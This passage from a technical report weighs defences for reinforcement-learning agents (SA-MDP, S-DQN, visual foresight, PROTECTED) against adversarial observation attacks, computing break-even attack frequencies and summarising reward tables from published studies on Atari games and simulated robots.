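| Plain DQN with added noise, PGD | 0.576 | 0 | Never pays |

Visual foresight's loss on Freeway is much more certain than S-DQN's loss on RoadRunner. Visual foresight lost two points, about four times the standard error over ten games. S-DQN's average score was only 840 points below the plain DQN's, while its score typically varied by about 8,800 points from game to game, so the true break-even frequency could be zero or several per cent.

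The 94% for plain PPO is also fragile, because G is a difference of 0.006 between two low rewards, and the worst attack was not the same for both agents. Against the PA-AD attack alone, the figure is 82%. Under MAD, another of the four attacks, the noise lowered the reward, so adding it would never be worthwhile. In every case, adding noise to a plain PPO agent is hard to justify by the reward it saves.

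The formula makes the strong assumption that the attack stays fixed. An attacker who learned that a Freeway agent used visual foresight could switch from FGSM to OSFW(U) with a larger budget, and the gain would disappear. The attack frequency could also change, since attackers may target an agent less often the better its defence is.

The break-even calculation also assumes that a point lost under attack matters as much as a point lost in normal operation. If it matters k times as much, the break-even frequency becomes L/(L + kG). With k = 10, the frequency for visual foresight under FGSM falls from 6% to 0.6%. For a robot that an attack could destroy, k may be far larger. An average is then a poor guide, and the designer should count disasters separately.

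S-DQN can also be compared with RadialDQN, an agent that needs no smoothing. RadialDQN has a clean reward of 0.926 and earns 0.947 under PGD at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.989 and 0.818 for S-DQN. S-DQN therefore earns more on average if attacks of this strength occur in fewer than about a third of episodes.

### Training-time defences lose reward too

These losses might seem to be a price of acting on the inputs of a deployed policy. If so, a defence built in by training alone should avoid them. The clearest support comes from Ahmed's path-finding robots, which lost almost no clean success through adversarial training but about a third of it through smoothing at run time. (Ahmed describes a drop to about 65% for every policy, which can't be right for the two that had success rates below 60% to begin with.)

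Other results contradict the general claim. In Tekgul and Marchal's tests on Freeway without attacks, an agent trained with SA-MDP and given no run-time defence scored 30 points, a loss of four. The agent with visual foresight lost only two.

In return, SA-MDP protected against a wider range of attacks. It scored 30 under OSFW(U) at ε = 0.01, compared with 20.9 for visual foresight. By the same break-even calculation, SA-MDP is the better choice if that attack occurs in more than 18% of games. Under FGSM at the same ε, visual foresight scored higher both with and without the attack.

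Not all SA-MDP agents lose as much as four points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* and trained one version that scored 33.9 on clean Freeway. But that version scored only 23.7 under PGD with a budget of 1/255, which is less than half the 0.01 budget in Tekgul and Marchal's test. The agent that lost four points may therefore have gained robustness in return, although the two tests used different attacks.

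Training against attacks can also go badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents in the simplest way, by attacking half of the training steps:

| Robot | Plain PPO | PPO with half of training under attack | SA-MDP, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 3,523 and 3,704 |
| Walker | 4,620 | −11 | 4,912 and 4,487 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 6,624 and 6,401 |

All of these rewards were measured without an attack. The simple method made the policies fail, while SA-MDP matched or beat plain PPO in most cases. Ahmed's later adversarial training, which was more successful, included a penalty taken from SA-MDP.

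Xiong and colleagues compared detect-and-denoise with ATLA, another training method. Across the five robots, ATLA agents earned on average about 91% of the clean reward of undefended PPO, and PPO agents with detect-and-denoise earned about 98%. The ATLA agents came from separate training runs, so some of the gap may be due to variation between runs rather than robustness.

S-PPO is also evidence against the claim, because it acts on every deployed input and still raised the average clean reward. It gained most on the Humanoid robot, as did SA-MDP, which adds nothing at run time. Zhang and colleagues point out that Humanoid is usually hard to train and suggest that a robust objective helps. S-PPO's gain may likewise come from better training, and the noise at run time may add nothing to it or even reduce it. Testing a trained S-PPO agent with its noise switched off would show how the noise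 affects reward.

An agent loses clean reward whenever its defence makes it choose worse actions in normal situations. Altering either the agent's inputs or its network weights can do this, so the loss can occur whether a defence acts during training or afterwards.

### Whether some loss is unavoidable

Some loss is unavoidable when an attacker can make two situations that need different actions look like each other. Suppose a robot's goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the attacker can swap the two views. If the policy goes to the side shown in its view with probability p, and to the other side otherwise, it succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks and 1 − p under attack. Each percentage point of success gained under attack therefore lowers success without an attack by one point. Always following the view is best on average as long as fewer than half of the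 episodes are attacked.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with three states. The policy that is best without an attack earns nothing when the attacker shows it the wrong states, while a policy that acts at random earns less in normal operation but still earns something under attack. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state under the strongest attack. That result is about a trade-off between states, so it does not by itself prove a loss of clean reward.

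If the attacker's budget is too small to make such situations look alike, a policy could in principle choose the right action for every altered observation and lose no reward. A change of 0.01 per pixel in Freeway is probably that small, since a person could still see all the cars. The losses measured there would then come from imperfect training and prediction, which better methods could reduce.

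In practice, training for robustness often relies on a cruder rule, that attacks should change the policy's action probabilities as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward an attack can remove is at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in those probabilities, so SA-MDP penalises such changes during training. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest one-step reward, while the total discounted reward can never exceed 100 times that reward. If rewards are never negative, the bound is useful only when the probabilities change by less than about 0.5%. A policy that ignored its observations would satisfy the rule perfectly and earn very little, so too strong a penalty can easily lower clean reward. Tekgul and Marchal report that SA-MDP agents trained with a budget above 1/255 performed poorly.

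*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes a similar distinction between small and large disturbances, but for uncertainty about how the environment behaves rather than for altered observations. It proves that at least one policy that is optimal under normal conditions also comes close to the best possible worst-case reward. The gap is at most a constant times the size of the disturbance. When disturbances are small, a policy can therefore be close to optimally robust without losing any clean reward. When they are large, the bound is too weak to guarantee this, but that does not prove that a loss must occur.

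No general method yet predicts how much reward a particular agent will lose. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), which deals with disturbed actions, leaves an explicit model of the trade-off to future work and says that its own balance may depend on the task. Within a single training run in Ahmed's 2026 experiments, versions of the policy chosen for success under attack had slightly lower clean reward but much better worst-case results than versions chosen for clean success.

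### Switching a defence on only when needed

A single fixed policy has to use the same compromise in every episode. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, instead train several policies and let the system learn which to use. Their method, PROTECTED, works as follows:

1. During training, the program builds a set of policies one at a time. It looks for a new policy that does much better than all the existing ones against some attacker, including weak attackers.
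2. At the start of each episode after deployment, the system picks a policy at random according to a set of weights, which are equal at first.
3. At the end of the episode, it uses the total reward to update the weights, so that policies that have done well become more likely.

The system doesn't need to detect attacks, so it has no false alarms. It also doesn't need an estimate of how often attacks occur. It gradually shifts to the policy with the best clean reward if attacks are rare, or to a more robust one if they are common.

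With five policies, PROTECTED had higher clean rewards than three robust training methods on all four robots in the test. The table compares it with the best of the three in each column:

| Robot | Clean reward, best alternative | Clean reward, PROTECTED | Under PA-AD, best alternative | Under PA-AD, PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
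| HalfCheetah | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

The comparison has no undefended agent, so it doesn't show whether PROTECTED avoids losing reward when nobody is attacking. The Walker result is too high to come from adaptation alone, since the plain PPO agent that Zhang and colleagues trained for this robot earned only 4,620. Training several policies probably produced a better one, apart from any gain from adaptation. PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as the alternatives.

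Learning which policy to use also costs reward. Liu and colleagues found that the system identified the best policy within 800 episodes. Their guarantee is much weaker. After T episodes with K policies, the average shortfall from the best single policy in the set is at most

2√(K ln K / T)

as a share of the highest possible reward. For five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20%. Getting it down to 1% takes about 320,000 episodes, which is feasible for a video game but not for most robots. The system also needs an accurate reward after each episode, so an attacker must not be able to falsify the score.

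Liu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can efficiently compete with the best possible policy against every attacker. In their worst case, the attacker makes the policy confuse states that behave very differently. They expect the result may not apply when the attacker can make only small changes and similar states behave alike.

On the Ant robot, PROTECTED did better on average than the fixed policies when PA-AD attacks were intermittent. But its guarantee is only relative to the best single policy over the whole period, so PROTECTED may still choose the wrong policy in some episodes. It also chooses a policy only at the start of each episode, so it can't respond to an attack that begins partway through.

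A detector could respond sooner by switching to a robust policy when it raises an alarm. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar proposed a related design in 2018, in which a master agent detects an attacker and switches between several policies. With switching, false alarms would reduce the score fairly little. On Freeway, playing a whole clean game with the SA-MDP agent loses four points, so switching to it after a false alarm should lose no more than about four. Even if 63% of clean games had a false alarm, the average loss would be about 2.5 points out of 34. If the detector missed the attack, however, the agent would keep playing with the unprotected policy.
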